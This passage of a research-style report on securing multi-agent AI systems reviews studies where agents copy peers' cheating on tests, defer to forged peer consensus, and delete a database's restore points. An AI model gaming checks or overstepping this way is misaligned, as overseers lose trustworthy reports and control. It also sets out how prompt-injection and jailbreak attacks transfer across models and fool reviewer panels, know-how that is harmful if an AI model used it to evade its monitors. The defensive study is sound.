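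The large networks had 256 agents, and each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

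Eleven percent of the 191 unplanted agents is about 21 per network, but only six agents could see the planted cheater in the first round, so most of the early cheats must have had another cause. Vaid found a likely one in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test and none cheated when the record was empty. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also had a planted cheater. The spread evidently depends on the task as well as on the model and the number of contacts.

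Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. In the networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, a warning worked far better before the system had accepted the cheat. Once the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record carried no label. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. New agents that received only their notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents with no such history.

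Similar reasoning appeared outside a controlled experiment, in the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside its task and then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson cautions that agents probably found the message board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have encouraged an existing tendency. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. If several developers train their models this way, models from different companies could share that habit.

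### Agreeing with the group against the evidence

The case for diversity depends on different agents continuing to give different answers once they work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways a group can reach a false consensus. Agents on the same model may make the same mistake separately, or agents may move towards whatever answer the others seem to favour. The second can happen even in a team that uses different models, and it removes the benefit of that diversity.

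Even a little conformity makes agents fail together more often. The two vetoing reviewers described earlier let through only 1% of bad requests because their 10% failure rates were independent. If the second reviewer instead reads the first one's verdict, adopts a wrong approval half the time, and otherwise judges for itself, the pair lets through 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%. Even if it adopts a wrong approval only 13% of the time, the pair lets through 2.2%, more than double the original rate.

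*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested much stronger pressure by giving a model a logical problem along with a statement that other named models, acting as auditors, supported a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on tasks based on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and from 100% to 23% on tasks based on SWE-bench, a programming test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the wrong answer.

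GPT-5.4 had often worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. On the programming-based tasks, Shehata and Li scored the validity of its written reasoning at 0.68 on average, but only 23% of its final answers were correct. In other cases it adopted no answer and stopped working on the problem. Groups of auditors from the model's own family did more damage than mixed groups. Changing the order of two auditors' names in the prompt could also move accuracy from 37% to 61%, which sensible use of their evidence would not explain. The auditors existed only as text in the prompt, so these results are about a model reading claims about its peers, not live agents that can question each other. Forging such claims may be enough for an attacker to mislead the model.

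Two further studies suggest that disagreement missing from a group's discussion often survives in the agents' internal activity or private views. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that models that gave in to a majority still internally represented the premise behind their original answer. This does not mean that they believed it, and in one of the models, strengthening that premise failed to bring the answer back. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in a group privately opposed a position. When asked in private after the discussion, agents underestimated this opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An orchestrator that reads only the public discussion would probably underestimate it too.

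Mixing models reduces the pressure to conform, but only because models discount outsiders, whether or not the outsiders are right. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers had supposedly agreed on. The models abandoned their own answer for it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, and 6.9% of the time when the peers were labeled as a different model family. The rate was lower still, at 4.2%, when the agents were arbitrarily divided into a blue group and a green group and the peers belonged to the other group.

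The same tendency can make a correct second opinion counterproductive. Soffer and colleagues added one peer that gave the correct answer. When that peer belonged to the other group and the wrong majority belonged to the model's own, average conformity across several kinds of group rose to 21.4%, from 16.7% without the peer. A company that adds one reviewer from another group to a uniform team and lets all the agents discuss the request could therefore make them more likely to accept the majority's mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity to unlabelled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

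## Attacks that work on several models, and attackers who adapt

The argument for diversity holds only if an attacker cannot easily find one attack that defeats every reviewer. The database company's second reviewer adds no protection against a memo that deceives both reviewers, whether by chance or because the attacker designed it to.

### Why attacks transfer

Researchers usually measure transfer by taking attacks that succeeded against one model, the source, and running them unchanged on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share that succeed on the target. It helps to rerun the attacks on the source too, because a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, and an attack that worked once may not work again.

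Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, ten times each. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They measured a prompt's strength by its average score on the source model and used its best score on the target model to judge whether it had transferred.

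They also compared the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of neighbouring prompts in two models, the models' similarity is

|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

which is 1 if the models group the prompts identically and 0 if they share no neighbours. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on the other when the two were similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so choosing dissimilar models does not guarantee protection.

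Similarity between models also seems to cause attacks to transfer. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two more similar internally, and attacks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. An attacker who cannot examine a company's model may therefore be able to develop attacks on a model trained to imitate it.

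Developers create the same similarity by accident when they train on each other's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many attacks were needed to break every model in a pool. They tested eight models from five developers, so a count of eight would mean that every model needed its own attack. The average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the models trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus. These figures are upper bounds, since a better search might find attacks that work on more models.

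Breaking 85% of a pool of ten small models took 15% fewer attacks after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5%. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had a similar debate about combined defences in the 2010s. They were trying to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice but a classifier gets them wrong. Most single defences were weak, so combining several was an obvious idea. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested two combinations whose components were designed to work together and a third that combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with only small changes to the images.

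In 2019, Pang and colleagues trained the members of an ensemble to give diverse predictions. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated this defence and twelve other published ones in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers had tried to test their defences against adaptive attackers, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy broke all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues had to tune their attacks to each one.

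For tests with adaptive attackers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring a defense by the best attack on each image instead of by each attack's average over all images. If five attacks each succeed on a different fifth of the images, each has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image always succeeds.

There is a simple reason why averaging several classifiers does not stop such an attacker. The usual attack calculates how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error, then makes the changes that increase it most. If an ensemble averages M members, and member j has error L_j(x) on image x, the attacker can use the average error

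L(x) = (1/M) × [L₁(x) + … + L_M(x)]

The average error of an ensemble's members is a single function, so an attacker can follow its slope just as with one classifier. Suppose the ensemble has M members whose slopes are equally steep but perpendicular to each other. A small step along the average slope then raises each member's error by 1/√M as much as a step of the same size aimed at that member alone. With four members, the attacker needs a change about twice as large as with one. Diversity stops the attack completely only if the slopes oppose each other, so that any change that raises one member's error lowers another's.

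A veto rule is harder to beat than an average, but an attacker can still guide the search with the average and then check whether every member has failed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did much the same with language models, scoring each candidate text by its average effect on all the models it had not yet beaten.

### Public competitions

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer between recent AI agents comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus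 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus only 1–5% of the time, and those that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on it. An attack that beats the strongest model therefore tends to beat weaker ones, but the reverse is rare.

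A company that adds a weaker reviewer to a strong one can gain less protection than it expects. If failures were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have stopped about 91% of the attacks that beat Opus, since it resisted that share of all attempts. In the rerun it stopped at most 56%, though the comparison is rough because the attempts on Gemini included many poor ones. Attacks repeated on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten also failed up to half the time. A second copy of Opus might therefore have protected the company about as well as many of the other models.

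The competition also produced a nearly universal attack. One participant submitted 63 almost identical texts that succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another template, from an earlier Gray Swan competition, that needed only minor changes between tasks. It worked for 45% to 58% of the harmful behaviours on three Gemini models, and for 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. The paper also reports that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, so using models from different developers gives some protection.

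Participants could take an idea that had worked on one model and try it on the next, which probably inflates the transfer rates. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Gray Swan has repeated the newer competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Copies, committees and stacks under attack

Adding copies of a model helps against the model's random mistakes but much less against inputs that mislead every copy. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) had up to 25 copies of one model vote on mathematics problems, some with added punctuation or spelling errors. Average accuracy rose from 66% with one copy to 77% with 25. Voting recovered most of the accuracy lost to light punctuation noise, but spelling errors taken from Wikipedia lowered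 accuracy by about 8 points however many copies voted. This was a mild test, because nobody designed the errors to defeat the vote.

Mixed committees look much better in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers attacks on AI judges. The attack repeatedly rewrote a text to make the judge change its verdict or move its score by at least two points. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model, Gemma-3-4B. Majority votes by three, five and seven different models reduced this to 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. Preliminary tests with committees from a single model family showed a much smaller improvement.

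However, Gemma was the weakest of the five single judges tested. The strongest, Claude 3 Opus, was deceived 42.9% of the time, so the committee of three was hardly better than the best single judge.

The seven-judge committee did better than independence can explain. If seven judges as resistant as Claude 3 Opus failed independently, a majority would fail about 35% of the time, but the committee failed only 19.3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that most members faced an attack made for a different model, and attacks transferred between open models only 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Maloyan does not describe an attacker who optimised against the whole committee, so the 19.3% probably reflects how well a committee resists attacks that were not designed for most of its members.

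Alotaibi and Ahmed did test attackers who knew the whole defence. Their attack succeeded 74% of the time against an unprotected Vicuna-7B, an old open model. One of their seven safeguards, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3% by itself. The other six used quite different methods, and the best of them cut it to 65%. All six together cut it to 57%, although the rate expected from their separate results was 47%. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

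One of the six, a filter for improbable text, shows how this can happen. It blocked every prompt that ended in a known string of gibberish but none of 100 attacks written in fluent sentences, so it would have seemed perfect if tested only on a fixed list of gibberish attacks. The classifier's 3% also depended on the attack, since a different one with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the time.

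### When diversity only raises the cost

Suppose an attacker's attempts defeat the stronger reviewer with probability q, and a share t of those also defeat the second reviewer. If each reviewer has a veto, an attempt succeeds with probability q × t, so the attacker needs 1/(q × t) attempts on average instead of 1/q, which is 1/t times as many. Diversity therefore increases the attacker's work without preventing success whenever some attacks defeat both reviewers but are rarer, or harder to find, than attacks that defeat the stronger one. It prevents success only if no attack that the attacker has the resources to find, including attacks designed for the pair, defeats both.

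With the competition's figures for Opus, q is 0.5% and t is between 0.44 and 0.81. The attacker needs about 200 attempts against Opus alone and between 250 and 450 against the pair. The increase hardly matters if attempts are free and unlimited. If the company suspends an account after ten refusals, adding the second model lowers the attacker's chance of success per account from about 5% to between 2% and 4%, which may be useful if new accounts are expensive.

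### Secrecy and random choice

The company could keep its choice of reviewers secret. In the competition, participants saw each model under a random name but still broke all of them. Watching how the agents responded and trying again was evidently enough. Secrecy should work better where an attacker gets little feedback, for example if every refused ticket gets the same reply regardless of which reviewer refused it or why.

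Changing the reviewers regularly is a form of moving-target defence, in which a system's configuration changes so often that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It does not stop attacks that also work on the new model. The rerun included one model that participants had not attacked, Gemini 3 Pro. The old attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that drop probably comes from the newer model being more robust, rather than from the attackers not having targeted it.

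A company can also pick one reviewer at random for each request. Attackers may know all the candidates, but they can't know which one will be picked. Suppose there are m reviewers, and an attack always works on one of them and works on each of the others with probability t. The attack then succeeds with probability 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × t, the same factor that slowed the spread of an attack through a mixed network. With four reviewers, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time if the attack never transfers, and between 58% and 86% of the time at the transfer rates of the attacks that beat Opus.

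Choosing a reviewer at random requires only one review per request, but it protects less well than giving every reviewer a veto. Even if an attack fools only one of four reviewers, an attacker who can submit the same request five times has a 76% chance of drawing that reviewer at least once, whereas four reviewers with vetoes would stop every attempt. If the reviewers differ in quality, random choice can also be worse than always using the best one, because the weakest reviewer sometimes decides alone.

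### A refusal and a fixed rule

All these reviewers read text that the attacker can write. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares defences that depend on a model's judgement of such text with defences that do not. The agent in the experiment could transfer money, send email and delete files. One defence told the model to ignore instructions in outside content. Another was a gate that allowed risky actions only if the platform had recorded a confirmation, so a sentence claiming that the user had confirmed had no effect. Yin also tested a keyword filter and limits on details such as the recipient of a payment.

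| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success after seven rounds of rewriting | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the model | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20% | 83% | 20 of 20 |
| Limits on details | 7% | 30% | 20 of 20 |

The warning and the gate have the same attack success rate for different reasons. By the seventh round, attackers had got the model behind the gate to propose the forbidden action in 83% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the warning, the model still proposed the action in 37% of cases but omitted details needed to carry it out. This omission is one model's behavior, and a different model or a better attack might change it. The seven-round test had only 30 cases, so a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

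Yin then tested two combinations of defenses on other benchmarks. With the warning and keyword filter, the attack success rate rose from 0% on the first test to 1.9% on a set of banking tasks, and one attack in 16 succeeded on a third test. With the gate and limits, the rate was 0% on the first test, 0.5% on the banking tasks and 0% on the third test. The three attacks that succeeded were all password changes, which the rules did not properly cover. The gate and limits gave no measurable protection in three other sets of tasks, including travel and office work. Their fixed list of approved recipients suited banking better than work where legitimate recipients keep changing.

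A fixed rule therefore gives a stronger guarantee than a refusal, but only for the actions it covers and only while its records are intact. Yin cites a related defence that stopped every attack when its records were intact but let 8.8% through when a tenth of the confirmations were forged.

For the database company, such a rule could require an entry in an approvals log that only the security team can write to. The memo that deceives both AI reviewers would fail this check, because no wording can create the entry. The attacker would also have to break into the log. The rule would not catch a mistaken change that the security team really approved, so the company still needs reviewers who read the request.

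## Voting, vetoes and other ways to combine different agents

A sound reviewer can save the database only if the system acts on its objection, and whether it does depends on how the company combines the reviewers' verdicts. The table compares five ways to combine verdicts from five reviewers. "Defeating" a reviewer means deceiving it or taking control of it.

| Combination rule | Reviewers an attacker must defeat | What happens to legitimate requests |
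|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | They go ahead unless three reviewers object |
| Veto | 5 | One mistaken or compromised reviewer stops them |
| Escalation on disagreement | 5, or at least 1 and the person who decides | One objection delays them |
| Summary by an aggregator | No fixed number, sometimes 1 | It depends on how the aggregator weighs objections |
| Answer most similar to the others | Usually 3, fewer if honest answers vary | They go ahead if most answers favour them |

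Only a veto lets one sound reviewer prevent the harm alone. Under escalation, the reviewer also needs the person who receives the disputed request to decide correctly.

### Majority votes and vetoes

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared majority votes by mixed and uniform panels. Panels of three small models judged whether other models' answers to 5,000 prompts were harmful, and a much larger model supplied the reference labels. The mixed panels were all 20 trios from a pool of six models, and the table gives their median results. The uniform panel was three copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

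| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught (mixed, uniform) | Harmless answers flagged (mixed, uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6%, 49.6% | 3.5%, 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4%, 51.4% | 4.7%, 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6%, 30.6% | 2.9%, 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5%, 37.9% | 10.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2%, 36.6% | 12.9%, 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues count the GLM results as the clearest success for mixing because the mixed panels raised fewer false alarms. But those panels also caught fewer harmful answers, as any more lenient panel would. On the Qwen models, the mixed panels caught more harmful answers but raised more false alarms. The typical mixed panel did not do better on both measures in any row, so these results are weak evidence that diversity improves a majority vote. There was also only one uniform panel, which makes it hard to separate the effect of mixing from Llama's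 particular behavior.

The number of judges who flagged an answer was more informative than the verdict. Answers flagged by more judges were more likely to be harmful, and the most important difference was between one flag and two. A company could therefore block answers that all three judges flag and send those with split votes to a person.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a stricter system for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure. Reviewers from different model families, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator, examine each proposed change and the evidence for it, but cannot make changes themselves. A change goes ahead only if the weighted approvals pass a threshold and no reviewer in a critical role objects with high confidence. The threshold rises with the possible damage. He and Yu score that damage by the worst single aspect of a change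 rather than the average, so an irreversible deletion counts as dangerous even if the data are not sensitive.

The tests used 500 scenarios. On held-out scenarios that were clearly safe or unsafe, the system approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer. It also did better than panels whose members shared a model. The results leave out ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers are most likely to disagree and where an attacker would probably try to hide a harmful request.

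### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

Engineers of distributed systems say that a member of a group has a Byzantine fault when it may do anything, including staying silent or sending different members conflicting messages. A group that has to reach agreement by exchanging messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones.

If f of the n members may be faulty and never reply, the group must be able to decide after n − f replies. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies received may be lies. The other n − 2f replies are honest, and they outnumber the lies only if n − 2f is greater than f. So n must be greater than 3f, and tolerating one fault takes at least four members.

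The database company has an easier problem, because a trusted orchestrator collects every verdict and can treat a missing one as a refusal. With 2f + 1 reviewers, a majority vote then gives the right result despite f faulty ones. Under a veto rule, f + 1 reviewers are enough to stop f faulty ones from approving a bad change. Neither number holds if an attacker controls the orchestrator.

These formulas set how many faulty agents a group can tolerate, whatever caused the faults. He and Yu warn that the usual assumption of independent faults is unsafe for language models. Seven agents that must agree among themselves can tolerate two faults. If three of them run on the same model and a forged memo deceives it, that single attack causes three faults. For a group of 3f + 1 agents, which tolerates f faults, to survive a flaw in any one backbone model, at most f agents can run on each model, so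 the group needs at least four models. Even then, a memo that deceives two of the four can cause more than f faults.

Agreement also doesn't make a decision good. He and Yu describe an agent that, while trying to free disk space, misunderstands a folder named "active" and deletes a database's only restore points. A consensus protocol would make every machine carry out the same deletion.

### Aggregators that summarise

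In many systems, a language model reads all the answers and writes a combined one instead of applying a voting rule. This is convenient when the answers are plans or reports rather than verdicts, but it lets the attacker write text that the deciding model reads.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* tested a mixture of agents, in which several models answer a question and further layers of models combine and improve the answers. With six agents in three layers, Llama 3.1 70B reached a win rate of 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. One agent instructed to deceive reduced this to 37.9%, cancelling the whole benefit of using several agents. On a reading-comprehension test, accuracy fell by 48.5%. Defences partly inspired by the way Venice elected its doge recovered most of the loss, so the damage came largely from how the system combined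 the answers.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies stronger attacks of this kind. In its systems, a manager, which corresponds to the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and gives each part to a group of ten agents. The agents answer separately, and the manager combines their answers. The attacker controls two of the ten agents in one group, and can coordinate them and make them send anything. In some tests the attacker also knows the honest agents' answers, the combination rule or the manager's backbone model.

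In the attack that Wang and colleagues call response manipulation, the attacker improves false answers by trial and error on a private imitation of the system. They tested it on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, against five existing ways of combining answers. One summarises all the answers, and another first removes those that look like prompt injection. Two choose the answer with the highest confidence score, and the fifth has several models grade each answer. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded up to 100% of the time. An attacker with none of the three kinds of knowledge still made the summarising system give a wrong answer on 61% of the news tasks, and a specific wrong answer on 49%.

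Knowledge of the combination rule mattered most. Against the system that grades answers, these were the average rates at which the attacker caused a wrong final answer:

| What the attacker knew | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 50% |
| Honest answers and the manager's model | 52% |
| Combination rule and the manager's model | 87% |
| All three | 92% |

Keeping the rule secret would therefore have helped this system, but an attacker who controls two of ten agents and succeeds half the time is still a serious threat. The eight honest agents were not enough to protect the result in any of the cases.

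### Choosing the answer most like the others

Wang and colleagues propose SecMAS, a defence that chooses one of the agents' answers instead of writing a new one. It adapts a machine-learning method for combining numerical updates when some contributors may be malicious. The manager first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for answers with similar meanings.

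Let m be the number of agents and f the largest number that might be malicious. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, and the manager uses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and f = 2, each score adds up six similarities. Two malicious agents can raise each other's scores by sending identical text, but the other five similarities in each score must come from comparisons with honest answers.

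SecMAS cut the attack success rate to 2% or less, even when the attacker knew everything and designed the attack for this rule. It also kept successful attacks rare when three of the ten agents were malicious. It failed when the operator set f to 1 and two agents were malicious. Raising f hardly affected answer quality, so Wang and colleagues recommend f = m/2 − 1, which is 4 for ten agents.

They also proved a guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, then the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

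C = 1 + 2√[(m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)]

For ten agents, C² is about 10 when f = 2, so if the honest answers all have similarities above 0.98, the chosen answer's similarity is above about 0.80. When f = 4, C² is 25 and that minimum falls to about 0.50. But even without an attack, the final answers in the experiments had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the reference answers. If the individual answers were no closer than that, the guaranteed minimum would be below −1, which every answer satisfies. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem is.

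In two further experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of backbone models and the number of agents. Attacks succeeded less often on average as the pool of backbones grew from two to eight. This is useful evidence for diversity, because the attacker knew the combination rule and could design the attack around it. But the smallest pool already had two models, and adding models can also change the average quality of the agents. When a group had only one agent, an attacker who controlled it always succeeded. Increasing the group from five to 20 agents, while keeping a fifth of them malicious, reduced the attacks' success rate only slightly.

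### When honest agents share an error or disagree

The guarantee requires nearly all honest agents to be right, though they need not fail independently. Suppose an attacker controls none of the company's ten reviewers but deceives seven of them with a forged memo. SecMAS then selects one of the seven mistaken answers because each matches six others, while the answers from the three reviewers that noticed the forgery look like outliers. A rule that discards unusual answers is therefore a poor choice for a company that adds an unusual model because it may notice what the others miss.

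The experiments did not test this case, because the attacker's false material went to the manager, not the honest agents. The tasks also made agreement likely, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each task and its reference answer, and Wang and colleagues kept only the tasks whose answer Claude Opus 5 confirmed. Competent reviewers disagree on many real requests.

Disagreement among honest agents makes the attacker's work easier. Suppose eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, so each scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Two malicious agents send identical answers whose similarity to the honest ones is x, so each scores 1 + 5x. They win if x is above 0.88, which leaves little room for a different message. If the honest answers have a similarity of only 0.6, the malicious ones win if x is above 0.52. The attacker benefits from perfect coordination, which honest agents that think differently can't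 match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may succeed when the quality of honest answers varies a lot.

Comparing reviews by similarity of meaning is also risky for the database company, because two long reviews can closely resemble each other even when one reviewer approves the deletion and the other doesn't. Each reviewer should return a verdict separate from the written review, so that the orchestrator can count it.

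### Fixed rules alongside AI reviewers

A company can combine an AI reviewer with fixed rules instead of adding more AI reviewers. In Yang's experiment, text-matching rules and an AI judge rarely missed the same action. Adding the rules to three AI judges stopped 17 to 28 of the dangerous actions that all three had missed, depending on the trio, while adding a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge counted as 1.26 to 1.34 independent checks, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs from a single company.

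Improving one check does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule-based check, the share of dangerous actions it missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules stopped none of those that the trios of judges had let through.

It is still uncertain whether rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no significant correlation between them, but had too little data to rule out a moderate one. On a set of risky shell commands from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway from failing together to failing independently. Most of the overlap seemed to come from commands that were hard for every check.

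None of these tests included an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for a version that also gets past the judge. A required entry in the approvals log does not have this weakness.

### When to ask another model or a person

Escalation saves work by reserving the most labor-intensive check for disputed cases, but its value depends on that check being available. One of the judges in Yang's study asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a person would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody was there to review them. Counting referrals as successes rather than misses changed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that asked for review most often.

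Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Before Diversity*, tested a rule for deciding when to consult different models at all. One trusted model answers a question three times. If the three answers agree, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, four models from other families also answer, and a further call produces the final answer from all the proposals. If the three answers agree on a share q of questions, and the trusted model is right on a share a of those while the mixed group would be right on a share b, then

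gain over always consulting the mixed group = q × (a − b)

On 180 difficult science questions, the three answers agreed 73% of the time. Where they agreed, the trusted model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the mixed group, so the rule scored 75.0% overall, 2.8 points above the mixed group. On the 48 questions where the answers differed, consulting other models gave 11 more correct answers than using the trusted model alone.

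Diversity helped only on some tasks. Always combining answers from different models scored 3.4 points higher than combining several answers from the trusted model on programming problems, but 2.2 points lower on the science questions. The agreement rule hardly mattered on the programming problems, because it compared programs as text and found a match on only 3 of 175.

These experiments measured accuracy without an attacker, and the rule could be dangerous as a defence. A memo that deceives the trusted model once may deceive it all three times, and the system would then never ask the model that could have recognised the forgery. Reviewer A from the earlier calculations wrongly approves a request from its hard tenth 55% of the time. Three runs of A all approve such a request 0.55³ = 17% of the time, while A and reviewer B, each with a veto, let it through only 2.75% of the time. A company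 could safely let three matching refusals settle a case, but it should send an approval of a destructive change to a different model even if all three of A's runs approve it.

### Computing, delay and false refusals

The agreement rule used by Li and colleagues needs three model calls when the answers match and eight when they don't, or 8 − 5q on average, where q is the fraction of questions on which they match. Always consulting the mixed group took six calls, so the rule saved calls only if the answers matched more than 40% of the time. It averaged 4.3 calls on the science questions and 7.9 on the programming problems. SecMAS needs a whole group of agents for each part of a task, though comparing their answers takes little computation.

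Reviewers can work at the same time, so adding more of them increases delay less than it increases computation. The system designed by He and Yu added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on how risky the change was. This delay hardly matters for a database migration but could matter for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes in sequence.

Mistaken objections may be the biggest drawback. In Chen and colleagues' results, the typical mixed panel flagged more than twice as many harmless answers from the Qwen models as the uniform panel did. Escalation turns such mistakes into delays instead of refusals, but somebody has to review them. According to He and Yu, people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly. An attacker can exploit this by submitting many harmless but unusual requests before the harmful one.

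## When a stronger agent makes the system less secure

Every extra reviewer uses computing time and rejects some legitimate work, so the database company may prefer to keep one reviewing sub-agent and upgrade it. Liu and colleagues found that a more capable sub-agent can make the system easier to attack. In the systems they tested, an attacker's request reaches the orchestrator through a sub-agent's report. They made 42,000 attack attempts across 12 orchestrator models and 7 sub-agent configurations. The mean attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the sub-agents became more capable, and the highest rate was 94.4%.

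They call the attack semantic hijacking. The attacker presents a harmful request as part of a plausible professional account, written in the field's terminology. Like the forged memo, the account contains no commands for a filter to catch.

### From a plausible account to a deleted table

Suppose the company receives a ticket to delete a table of old orders, described as a routine step in a data-retention programme. The terminology is correct and the reasons are sensible. A weak reviewer may not follow the explanation, but it notices the request for a deletion and reports that it can't tell whether the deletion is allowed.

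A stronger reviewer has the background knowledge to recognise that companies' retention programmes do delete old orders and that a database engineer might write such a ticket, so it accepts the ticket as legitimate. This knowledge also makes its report more assertive, and it perhaps states that the retention schedule requires the deletion. The orchestrator treats this confident endorsement as permission and deletes the table.

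The stronger reviewer may be right about everything else and still be wrong about whether anyone at this company ordered the deletion, which is the fact that matters. Its knowledge only helps it judge whether such a deletion would make sense.

Models also seem to check reassuring claims less than alarming ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. When falsely told that the code contained a safety check, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. Their accuracy never fell significantly when they were falsely told that a check was missing, because they looked for the check and found it. An attacker who wants an approval naturally makes reassuring claims.

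Telling the reviewer to be careful did not work reliably in either study. Liu and colleagues gave the sub-agents safety instructions without consistent success, and the wording that worked best in Liu and Gao's first tests failed on new code. A separate checking step worked better, in which one model call checked each note against the code and a later call saw which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Similarly, the database company could have one agent look up whether the retention programme exists before another reviews the ticket.

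### How much of the effect certainty explains

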